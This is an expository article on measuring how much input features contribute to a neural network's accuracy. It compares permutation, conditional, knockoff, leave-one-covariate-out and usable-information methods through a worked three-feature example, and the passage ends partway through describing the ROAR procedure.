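# Measuring how much input features contribute to a neural network's accuracy

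## What it means for a feature to contribute to accuracy

A feature importance measure gives each input of a predictive model a number for how much it contributes to the model's predictions or to their quality. Analysts use these numbers to find out which inputs a trained network relies on, to decide which measurements are worth collecting, and to learn about the process that produced the data. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that all work by removing features from a model and recording what changes, and they built more than 60 new methods by recombining parts of the existing ones.

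Researchers agree less about what the number should mean. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) call variable importance inherently subjective, but they find a consensus that it should at least relate to a feature's predictive power, meaning how much worse the predictions become without the feature. In this sense, a contribution score is the part of a model's performance attributed to one feature.

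### Models, loss and test data

A model is a function that takes numbers describing a case and returns a prediction. These numbers are the input features, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel, and the quantity to predict is the target, written Y. A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples with known answers until the predictions come close to those answers.

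A loss function assigns a penalty to a single prediction. When the target is a number, a common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and target, so predicting 3 when the true value is 5 gives a loss of 4. For classification, where the network outputs a probability for each class, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. Risk is the average loss over the distribution of possible cases. In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right, which equals one minus the risk when the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In the wider sense, a model is accurate when its risk is low under whichever loss function is used.

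Nobody observes the whole distribution, so analysts estimate the risk from a sample. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) averages the loss over a test set, an evaluation sample that is independent of the training data. Independence matters because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training examples. In the *Feature Importance* chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar trained a support vector machine on 200 examples with 50 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. The average absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data. An importance score computed on the training data would have made the random features look predictive. For this reason, *Model Interpretation*, in the R machine learning guide mlr3book, recommends an independent test set for every performance-based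 measure.

### Explaining a prediction, a model's outputs and its accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate each patient's chance of readmission. A doctor may ask why the estimate for one patient is so high. An auditor may ask which inputs the estimates depend on across all patients. A manager deciding which blood tests to keep ordering needs to know which inputs make the estimates accurate. The doctor needs a local explanation, which concerns a single prediction. The auditor and the manager both need what is called a global explanation, so their questions are easy to confuse.

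*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives each question its own formula. All three formulas start from the model's average output when only the features in some set S are known. The doctor wants to explain this output for one patient, and the auditor wants to explain its variance over all patients. The manager wants to explain its risk, which is the only one of the three quantities that involves the target Y. The risk is given a minus sign so that larger is better.

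Another practical way to tell the measures apart is to check whether they use Y. SHAP, a widely used method of local attribution, splits one prediction among the features, and analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases to get a global score. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that this average requires no labels. A score computed without the correct answers cannot measure accuracy, though it may still be useful to the auditor.

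A feature can strongly affect a model's output without making the model more accurate. Let W be a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, let the target be W plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model predict 2·W. All the variation in the output comes from W, so a sensitivity analysis gives W a score of 4, the variance of the output. The model's error is the noise minus W, which has an average square of 1 + 1 = 2. Always predicting 0 gives the same average squared error, so W adds nothing to this model's accuracy. Molnar's support vector machine shows the same problem in a trained model. Its outputs followed the 50 features closely enough to fit the training data, but no function of those features could have helped with new cases.

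Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prove in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that the two kinds of score coincide when the loss is squared error and the model always predicts the conditional expectation, which is the average of Y among cases with the same inputs. A trained network only approximates this expectation, and many networks use a different loss.

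A feature can contribute to accuracy without having a causal effect on the target. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never changes with it. It is irrelevant to risk if the best attainable risk is the same with or without it. It is causally irrelevant if setting its value by intervention leaves the distribution of the target unchanged. A barometer reading can lower the risk of a weather forecast, but moving the needle does not change the weather. The paper shows that tests of association and causation give the same result when an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, but most training data do not come from such experiments.

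### Predictive power for one model and for the best model

To turn the question about accuracy into a formula, Covert and colleagues need a rule for running a network on part of its input. Let D be the set of all features and S any subset of it. Their rule is to average the network's output over the values that the missing features could take, given the values of the features that are present:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

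With every feature present, this is the network itself. With none present it is a constant, the network's mean prediction $f_\varnothing$. The model-based predictive power of S is the drop in risk from that constant:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)]$$

Here ℓ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data distribution. Universal predictive power leaves the particular network out. It compares the best possible constant $\hat{y}$ with the best possible function g of the features in S:

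$$v(S) = \min_{\hat{y}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{y}, Y)] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_S), Y)]$$

For the overreacting model, the model-based power of W is 2 − 2 = 0. Its universal power is 1, because the best function of W predicts W itself and has an error of 1. If the model predicted 3·W instead, its squared error would be 5 and the model-based power of W would be −3. Universal power cannot be negative, because the best function can ignore its inputs.

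A low model-based score may therefore reflect a poor model rather than an uninformative feature. *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature with little importance for a weak model could be highly predictive for a better one. The two definitions give the same values for an optimal network under some losses. Covert and colleagues prove this for a model that outputs the conditional expectation under squared error, and for a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities under cross-entropy.

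For an optimal model under squared error, the predictive power of S equals the part of the variance of Y that the features in S explain (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024, *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*). If the loss is cross-entropy instead, it equals the mutual information between Y and those features, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y once their values are known.

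In practice, an analyst has neither the best model nor the whole distribution. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore distinguish a feature's importance in the population, the importance the fitted models would show if evaluated on the whole population, and the estimate from a finite evaluation sample. They call the gap between the first two model error and the gap between the last two estimation error. More test data reduces only the estimation error. The remaining model error is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the disease behind the readmissions, but not for someone who wants to know what this particular network gains from a feature, because the fitted network is then the object of study.

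### Four choices behind every score

Predictive power is a property of a set of features. To give each feature its own number, an analyst must first define the features, then decide how to remove them, which performance measure to compare, and how to divide credit among features that contribute jointly. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues treat the removal method, the model behaviour under study and the summary rule as independent choices, so any combination is possible.

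In a table, the columns are the obvious features. Images have no such natural units, and Fumagalli and colleagues observe that users often group features when single ones mean little. Covert and colleagues retrained a network on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, leaving out one pixel at a time. Performance hardly changed, and the resulting scores were meaningless. The strokes clearly matter to the classification, but a single pixel is too small a unit for this kind of removal. An identified feature can be anything an analyst names in advance and can remove, alter or record, including a colour, a sentence or a whole soundtrack.

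A network with a fixed number of inputs cannot run with one of them missing, so removing a feature means either replacing its values or retraining the network without it. The replacement can be a default value such as zero. Permutation importance uses the feature's values from other examples, which ignores any relation to the remaining features. Conditional sampling draws values that fit the remaining features. Leaving one covariate out (LOCO) retrains the network without the feature. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025) classifies importance methods by how they remove features and by how they compare performance.

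Whether a feature contributes to accuracy can depend on the performance measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a case in which the target follows a bell curve, with one feature as its mean and another as its variance. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, so the variance feature adds nothing. Under a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution, the same feature is valuable because it determines how certain the forecast should be. The population also matters. *AICO* (2025), which proposes significance tests for features, describes importance as dependent on the data distribution, the prediction task and the method used to disturb the feature.

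How much accuracy a feature adds usually depends on which other features are present, which makes credit hard to divide. Raskutti and colleagues use the example of two fair coins and a target that equals 1 when the coins differ. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it completely. When two features are redundant, each is useful alone but unnecessary if the other is present. An analyst can measure how much accuracy a feature adds on its own, how much is lost when it is removed from the full set, or its average gain over all the orders in which the features could be added. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) uses that average.

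The right division depends on what the score is for. In an example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, a model predicts house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area, which carry overlapping information. Discounting the overlap makes sense for finding what each measurement contributes on its own, but it is misleading for listing useful predictors. For local attribution, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method makes assumptions and that users should report them with the result. The same advice applies to performance scores, where each of the four choices can change the ranking.

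### A running example

Three features and two models are enough to show where the measures part ways. Let X1 and X3 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, as when a database lists one measurement under two names. The target is

Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise,

where the noise is independent of the features and has mean 0 and variance 1. Model A computes 2·X1 + X3. Model B computes X1 + X2 + X3.

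X2 equals X1 in all data that can occur, so the two models make identical predictions on that data. Their only error is the noise, so each has a squared error of 1. The best constant prediction is 0, the mean of Y, and its squared error is the variance of Y, which is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Both models therefore reduce the squared error by 6 − 1 = 5, which is the model-based predictive power of the full feature set. The universal predictive power is also 5, because no model can do better than these two.

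Many theoretical treatments exclude data like this. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features or keeping one representative of each group. The example breaks that assumption because real inputs contain many near-copies, such as neighbouring pixels, and an exact copy keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

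Models A and B differ only on inputs that never occur, so no test set of real cases could distinguish them. For example, when X1 = 1, X2 = −1 and X3 = 0, A outputs 2 and B outputs 0. In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, X2 is functionally irrelevant to A, which does not use it, and functionally relevant to B. Some ways of removing a feature create such inputs, and the scores then depend on which of the two formulas the network computes.

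## Scrambling a feature in a trained network

The fastest way to remove a feature is to keep the trained network as it is and corrupt the feature's values in the test data. Permutation importance does this by shuffling the feature's column. Each case gets a value from another case, so the column keeps its distribution but no longer holds any information about the target. The score is the resulting rise in the network's average loss.

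Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data, so Breiman could test it on the cases it had not learned from, and he combined the scores of the separate trees at the end. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the complete model instead. This version needs nothing from the model except its predictions, so it also works for a neural network:

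1. Run the network on the test set and record its average loss.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the test cases. Leave the other features and the targets where they are.
3. Run the same network on the altered table and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, average the results, and go on to the next feature.

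Let $X_{-j}$ stand for all features except feature j, and $X'_j$ for a value of feature j from an unrelated case. The population score is then

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X'_j, X_{-j}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The repetitions are necessary because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues remove this randomness by pairing every case with the feature value of every other case, which takes 999,000 predictions for 1,000 test cases. When that is too many, they split the test set in half and swap the feature's values between the halves.

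### Ratio or difference

Fisher and colleagues divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, and call the result model reliance. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Values below 1 can occur when a model uses a feature incorrectly, for example by treating it as positively related to the target when the true relation is negative.

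Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio because it does not depend on the units of the target, so it can be compared across problems. But it depends on the model's original error. If scrambling a feature adds 8 to the squared error, the ratio is 9 for a model whose original error was 1, but only 3 for a model whose original error was 4. As the original error approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. They acknowledge that the difference between the two errors is more stable when errors are small, and suggest dividing it by the variance of the target if the units are a problem. The difference is also easier to relate to predictive power, because predictive power is also a drop in risk.

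### Why identical predictions get different scores

In the running example, model A (2·X1 + X3) and model B (X1 + X2 + X3) make the same predictions on all real cases, with a squared error of 1.

Shuffling X1 replaces it with an independent value X1′, also of variance 1. Model A's error becomes 2·X1 − 2·X1′ plus the noise. Its average square is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so X1 gets a score of 8. Model B still receives half of the signal through X2. Its error is X1 − X1′ plus the noise, which has an average square of 3, so X1 gets a score of 2. The same arithmetic gives the other scores and those for a variant that replaces every value of the feature with its mean, here 0.

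| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, feature shuffled | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Model B, feature shuffled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Model A, feature set to its mean | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B, feature set to its mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The scores differ between the models because shuffling X1 creates rows where it no longer equals its copy, X2, and the two formulas give different outputs on those rows.

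Neither set of permutation scores adds up to 5, the predictive power of the full feature set. One reason is that shuffling gives the network a wrong value instead of removing the feature, so the error includes the variance of both the wrong value and the right one. This doubles every score in the example, which is why model A's scores add up to 10. In model B, shuffling one copy also leaves the other unchanged, which limits the error. If an analyst shuffles X1 and X2 together, so that each pair stays intact, the score for the pair is 8 in both models. The separate scores of 2 in model B add up to only 4, because doubling a mistake quadruples its squared error. An analyst can shuffle any group of inputs together in this way, including a whole modality such as a soundtrack.

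Setting a feature to its mean avoids the doubling, and model A's scores then add up to exactly 5. The sum is exact only because the models are linear. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution, and both the target and the model's output equal its square. With the feature set to its mean of 0, the model always outputs 0 and has a squared error of 3. The best constant prediction, which is 1, has an error of only 2, so mean replacement has made the model worse than one with no information. The mean may also be a value that no case has, such as 0.3 for a yes-or-no feature. Using a constant can also create unrealistic inputs, since X1 = 0 with X2 = 1 is as impossible as any shuffled row. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that a constant such as zero raises the same difficulty as shuffling.

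### Rows that cannot exist

Shuffling a feature can create impossible combinations of values. If a dataset records gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contain no such cases, so the network has to extrapolate, and training does little to control what it outputs. The importance score still depends on those outputs.

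To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 cases ranked the two correlated features above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all features were independent, the rankings were correct. Linear regression ranked the features correctly in both settings, so the distortion requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently where there are no data.

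A second simulation, in which the target depended only on the first of two strongly correlated features, shows the mechanism. Within the range of the data, a random forest's output depended only on the first feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, it also varied with the irrelevant feature. A tree predicts by averaging the training cases in the same rectangular region. A region that covers an empty corner must extend along one axis or the other to reach any data, so some trees average cases that match on the irrelevant feature but differ on the relevant one. The predictions of a hundred neural networks trained on similar data differed more from one another with increasing distance from the data, and Hooker and Mentch argue that such fluctuations inflate the scores.

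The size of the problem varies from model to model. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation, the correlated features' scores were inflated only in the random forest. In the neural network, the scores were about as high as they would have been if the features had been independent. The researchers found a much worse case in the Boston Housing data, which describe house values in 506 areas with 13 features. They fitted a linear regression with products of feature pairs and shuffled ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots. The score was about 220, while the variance of the house values is only 84.3, so the model with ZN shuffled was far less accurate than predicting the mean for every area. When they allowed only plausible new values for ZN, the score fell to 0.72.

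For a neural network trained on the same data, RAD (access to highways) and TAX (the property tax rate) were the most important features under both unrestricted and restricted shuffling. But the unrestricted score for RAD was about 300% higher than the restricted one. Extrapolation may not explain the whole gap, because a restricted score measures only what a feature contributes beyond the information in the other features.

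### Redrawing a feature to fit the others

Conditional importance keeps the network fixed but draws the replacement value $X'_j$ from the distribution of feature j among cases with the same values of the other features, rather than from any case. In *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a method that Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, and the conditional score for wealth measures how much the model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide.

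In the running example, X1 and X2 determine each other, so redrawing either one changes nothing and both have a score of 0. X3 is independent of both, so redrawing it is the same as shuffling it, and its score is 2. Models A and B both get these scores. An exact conditional sampler produces only rows that can occur, so two models that agree on all such rows must get the same scores.

The sampler is hard to build because analysts rarely know the conditional distribution. When the other features take only a few discrete values, Fisher and colleagues swap values only between cases that match on all of those features. Alternatively, they use every pair of cases and weight each pair by how likely the resulting combination is. For continuous features, they use a regression to predict the feature from the others, then shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.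 In the promotion example, each person would receive the wealth expected at their age plus someone else's deviation from it.

This procedure assumes that the deviations have the same distribution at every age. If wealth varies more among older people, a 20-year-old may receive a retiree's deviation and end up with an implausible fortune or debt. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, where shuffling the residuals puts some points outside that range. To prevent this, they convert each feature's values to ranks, map the ranks onto a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals there, and convert the results back. The new values then stay within the observed range. They also have the right joint distribution if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after the conversion.

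In the package by Burk and colleagues, the Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only continuous features. Conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests can both handle a mix of numerical and categorical features. Adversarial random forests are more flexible but slower.

The choice of method can greatly change a feature's score. For ZN in the Boston regression, the rank-based residual method gave 0.72, but a second method that also preserves ZN's relationship with the other features gave 54. Small sampling errors can also make the score depend on the network's formula again. Suppose the sampler in the running example returns X1 plus an independent error of variance 0.1 instead of an exact copy. X1 then scores 0.4 in model A and 0.1 in model B, although the correct score is 0 in both.

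Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the conditional score of a feature with no information of its own tends to zero if either the predictive model or the sampler approaches the truth. This property, which they call double robustness, gives some protection against false positives and so helps to identify irrelevant features, but it does not guarantee the size of the other scores.

### Why the score for X3 is twice the LOCO value

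For LOCO, the best model retrained without X3 predicts 2·X1. Its error is X3 plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 2. Leaving out X3 therefore raises the risk by 1, whereas redrawing X3 gives a score of 2.

The factor of two holds more generally for squared error and a model m that outputs the conditional expectation of Y. Consider cases that have the same values of all features except feature j. Among them, the output m(X) varies around an average $m_{-j}(X_{-j})$, with some variance V. A model trained without feature j can at best predict this average, which adds V to its squared error. The network with a redrawn feature outputs m(X′) instead, a second independent draw around the same average. The squared difference between two independent draws is 2V on average:

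$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

$$\text{CFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m(X'))^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$$

CFI stands for conditional feature importance. The noise in Y adds the same amount to the risk before and after the removal, so it cancels out. For X3, the variance V is 1, so the scores are 1 and 2.

An analyst can therefore estimate the LOCO value without retraining by halving the conditional score. The analyst can also average the network's outputs over K redraws before computing the loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this lowers the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/K, so ten redraws would give X3 a score of 1.1. The relation is exact only for squared error and the ideal model. A trained network only approximates that model, so halving its score may not give the same result as retraining.

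### Knockoffs and semi-knockoffs

Some analysts need a list of relevant features with a known error rate more than they need to know how much each feature contributes. They can use knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without looking at the target. The analyst measures how much more important each feature is than its copy. A feature that adds no information about the target beyond the other features is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so the number of features that score well below their copies indicates how many of those that score well above are false discoveries. If 20 features score above their copies by at least some margin and one scores below by at least that margin, the method estimates the share of false discoveries among the 20 as (1 + 1)/20, or 10%.

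Good knockoffs are hard to make because swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. This condition is stricter than the one a conditional sampler has to meet for one feature at a time. Comparing features with their knockoffs is also hard with a neural network. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains that the obvious approach, comparing the network's loss before and after replacing a feature with its knockoff, does not give irrelevant features the required equal chances.

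Semi-knockoffs alter the feature in two ways instead of using exact copies. One regression predicts the feature from the other features, and a second predicts it from the other features and the target. Shuffling each regression's residuals produces an altered version of the data, and a statistical test compares the trained network's losses on the two versions. If the feature adds nothing, knowing the target does not help predict it, and both versions have the same distribution. If the feature is informative, the second version should stay closer to the original values and produce smaller losses.

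The method works with any trained model and needs no separate test set. Its exact error guarantees hold when the two regression functions are known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. Like knockoffs, the method assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so the guarantees do not cover X1 and X2 in the running example.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an importance score should describe how the network uses its inputs ("true to the model") or what the inputs reveal about the target ("true to the data"). Shuffling measures how the network uses its inputs. Model A uses only X1, and its permutation scores of 8 for X1 and 0 for X2 reflect this, while its conditional scores are 0 for both.

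Rows that are impossible now can also become possible later. If the database field for X1 starts to fill with random values while X2 remains correct, the squared error of model A will rise by 8 and that of model B by 2, which are the models' permutation scores for X1. Fisher and colleagues see such measures as a way to identify inputs that need precise measurement and situations in which a model may fail. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses a protected attribute would likewise object if the attribute scored zero only because the network also had a close proxy for it.

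Borgonovo and colleagues consider explanations that depend on extrapolation unreliable. Their objection is strongest when scrambling creates rows that will never occur, such as pregnant men, because the network's output for those rows doesn't affect its accuracy in use. Reyero Lobo and colleagues favour the data for a different reason. They want to learn about the process that generated the data, and they treat the network as a stand-in for that process. In their view, importance should be defined without reference to the network's errors, which affect only how it is estimated.

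They therefore question a distinction in Molnar's textbook, which describes conditional importance as a statement about one fixed model and LOCO as a statement about the learning algorithm. They argue that comparing the two methods is meaningful because both estimate the same population quantity, up to the factor of two. This argument is convincing for a network close to the ideal model. For a poor network, the scores can differ by much more than a factor of two, and Molnar's distinction then matters in practice.

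They also defend ordinary shuffling as a way to learn about the data. An ideal model does not depend on a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature leaves the loss unchanged. This argument assumes that no feature is an exact copy of another. Models A and B are both ideal, but X2, which adds nothing to X1, scores 0 in one and 2 in the other. With near-copies, the ideal model is unique, but a network trained on limited data may still divide its reliance between them arbitrarily. To address this ambiguity, Fisher and colleagues compute the range of scores over all models with nearly the best accuracy.

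Some methods lie between the two positions. Relative feature importance, which Burk and colleagues include in their package, redraws a feature given only a chosen subset of the others. For example, a hospital could redraw a blood test result to fit the patient's age and sex while ignoring the other blood tests. SAGE also has marginal and conditional versions.

The conditional score suits a hospital manager who wants to save on measurements, but only for decisions about one feature at a time. Dropping either X1 or X2 does not raise the error as long as the other remains. If the manager dropped both because each scored zero, the squared error would rise from 1 to 5.

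## Retraining the network without a feature

A hospital that stops ordering a blood test will train a new network on the remaining tests rather than feed shuffled or invented results to the old one. An ablation study directly measures how dropping the test affects the network's loss. The analyst trains one network with all the features and another without one of them, then compares their losses on the same test cases. The second network can make up for the missing feature by relying more on related ones, and it never receives an impossible combination of feature values.

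### Leave one covariate out

Statisticians call input features covariates, and they call the statistical form of the ablation study leave one covariate out, or LOCO. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed this procedure:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Train a model on the first part with all the features.
3. Delete feature j and train again on the same cases, using the same training method.
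4. For each case in the second part, subtract the absolute error of the full model from that of the reduced model.
5. Take the mean of these differences, or the median if a few extreme errors could distort the mean.

Lei and colleagues tested retraining without a feature on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 features, only five of which affected the target. Their model was the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Trained on half the cases, it kept the five relevant features and 12 irrelevant ones. They then refitted it without each of these 17 features in turn. On the other half of the cases, the typical error rose clearly when a relevant feature was removed and stayed about the same when an irrelevant one was.

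LOCO estimates a property of the population, which Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define as the performance lost when the best possible model has to do without a feature or group of features S. With a loss function ℓ and −S for the remaining features, the definition becomes

$$\text{LOCO}_S = \min_g \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_{-S}), Y)] - \min_f \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = v(D) - v(D \setminus S)$$

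where v is the universal predictive power. Williamson and colleagues call this intrinsic importance, as opposed to importance inside one fixed algorithm.

Their definition also works with other performance measures, such as classification accuracy, and whether a feature contributes anything can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose 75% of patients have a disease, and a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups, of whom 60% and 90% are ill. The best guess for every patient is "ill" with or without the test, so accuracy stays at 75%. But the test reduces cross-entropy by about 0.09 bits per patient, because the predicted probability of illness can be 60% or 90%, depending on the group, instead of 75% for everyone.

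### The total Sobol index

Engineers who study how a model's output responds to its inputs use a closely related quantity, the total Sobol index. A feature's index is the variance of the output when that feature varies as it does in the data and the others stay fixed, averaged over all settings of the others. This average is often divided by the output's total variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the undivided index equals LOCO under squared error if the model outputs the conditional expectation of Y. Dividing it by the variance of Y then gives the drop in R², the share of Y's variance that the model explains. In the running example, the index of X3 is 1 and the variance of Y is 6, so leaving out X3 lowers R² from 5/6 to 4/6.

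The index measures a loss of accuracy here, even though it does not use the target Y directly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that the target enters through the model's training, and they call the usual division between variance-based and loss-based measures artificial. Their argument holds only for an ideal model. If the target is W plus noise and the model predicts 2·W, the index is 4, although W adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

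### Redundant features and groups

In the running example, the best model without X1 computes 2·X2 + X3. Its only error is the noise, so leaving out X1 doesn't raise the squared error, and neither does leaving out X2. Leaving out X3 raises it from 1 to 2. The LOCO scores are therefore 0, 0 and 1. They add up to 1, although the three features together reduce the squared error by 5.

If the analyst removes X1 and X2 together, the squared error rises to 5, so the pair has a score of 4. As with conditional importance, a score of zero means only that a feature adds nothing when all the others are present, so removing two features that each score zero can still raise the error.

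One solution is to treat related features as a group. With X1 and X2 in one group and X3 in another, the scores are 4 and 1, which add up to the full 5. Rinaldo and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, note that LOCO extends to several features without conceptual difficulty. But the analyst has to choose the groups, and 20 features can form more than a million of them. Another solution is to drop one feature at a time and recalculate the scores after each step. Once X2 is gone, the score of X1 rises from 0 to 4, so the analyst knows to keep X1.

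Near-copies cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose X2 equals X1 plus an independent error of variance 0.1. The best model without X1 uses X2 instead, and its squared error rises by only 4 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.36. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard such low scores as a distortion. Their correction, as described by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, divides the score by the variance of X1 that the other features cannot predict. Here that variance is 0.1/1.1, so the corrected score is 4, the square of X1's coefficient in the formula for Y. The corrected score describes the formula, but it would mislead a hospital manager, because dropping X1 would raise the squared error by only about 0.36. The correction fails for an exact copy because it divides zero by zero.

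### Training on one feature alone

The reverse procedure trains a separate model on each feature alone and compares each model with the best constant prediction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call it leave one covariate in. The score of feature i is v({i}), its universal predictive power. A model trained only on X1 predicts 2·X1 and reduces the squared error from 6 to 2, so X1 scores 4. X2 also scores 4, and X3 scores 1.

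| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum of the three | X1 and X2 as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the full set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Used alone | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The single-feature scores count the signal in X1 and X2 twice, whereas LOCO does not count it at all. For features that are useful only in combination, the single-feature scores omit the signal and LOCO counts it twice. If the target is whether the two fair coins differ, both single-feature scores are zero, but removing either coin lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. The LOCO scores then add up to 100 percentage points, although the two coins together raise accuracy by only 50.

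A single-feature model can also give a positive score to a feature that adds nothing to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider a target proportional to one feature and a second feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with it. Used alone, the second feature explains 36% of the target's variance, but its LOCO score is zero. They propose as a minimum requirement that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information about the target to the other features. LOCO meets this requirement under their assumptions, which exclude exact copies, but single-feature scores do not. The requirement suits someone looking for a short list of predictors better than someone who wants to know which measurements could replace each other.

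### Usable information

Universal predictive power allows any function of the features, including functions that no network could learn. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the original text, but a language model can extract almost none of it. To account for this, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the comparison to a chosen family of models $\mathcal{V}$:

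$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[X](Y)]$$

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct answer when it receives X, f[∅](Y) is the probability it assigns without any input, and inf is the lowest average loss the family can reach. The difference is called V-information, or usable information. It is the same as predictive power under cross-entropy, except that it uses the best member of the family instead of the best possible function. If the family contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. For linear models with a fixed normal error, it equals R² times the variance of the target. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when someone processes the input, for example by decrypting it.

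*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates the usable information in a text by training a language model twice, once with the text and once with an empty string, and comparing the losses on new examples. In SNLI, one of the paper's datasets, each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For the language model BERT, the full pair contained an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits of usable information, depending on the class. The hypothesis alone contained 0.55 to 0.59 bits, and the premise alone contained almost none.

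A feature's measured contribution also depends on which features the network already has. In the same results, the premise appears useless alone, but adding it to the hypothesis provides another 0.5 to 0.7 bits. Comparing the hypothesis alone with both sentences together is the usable-information version of LOCO. The score for the hypothesis alone reveals a flaw in the dataset, because one sentence should not be enough to tell how it relates to another. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to annotation artefacts, which are accidental patterns in the way people wrote the hypotheses for each class.

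### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

A single pixel is too small a unit for an ablation study. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, remove many pixels at once instead. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), tests heatmaps, which are local attributions that score every pixel of an image:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
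2. In each image, replace a set percentage of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

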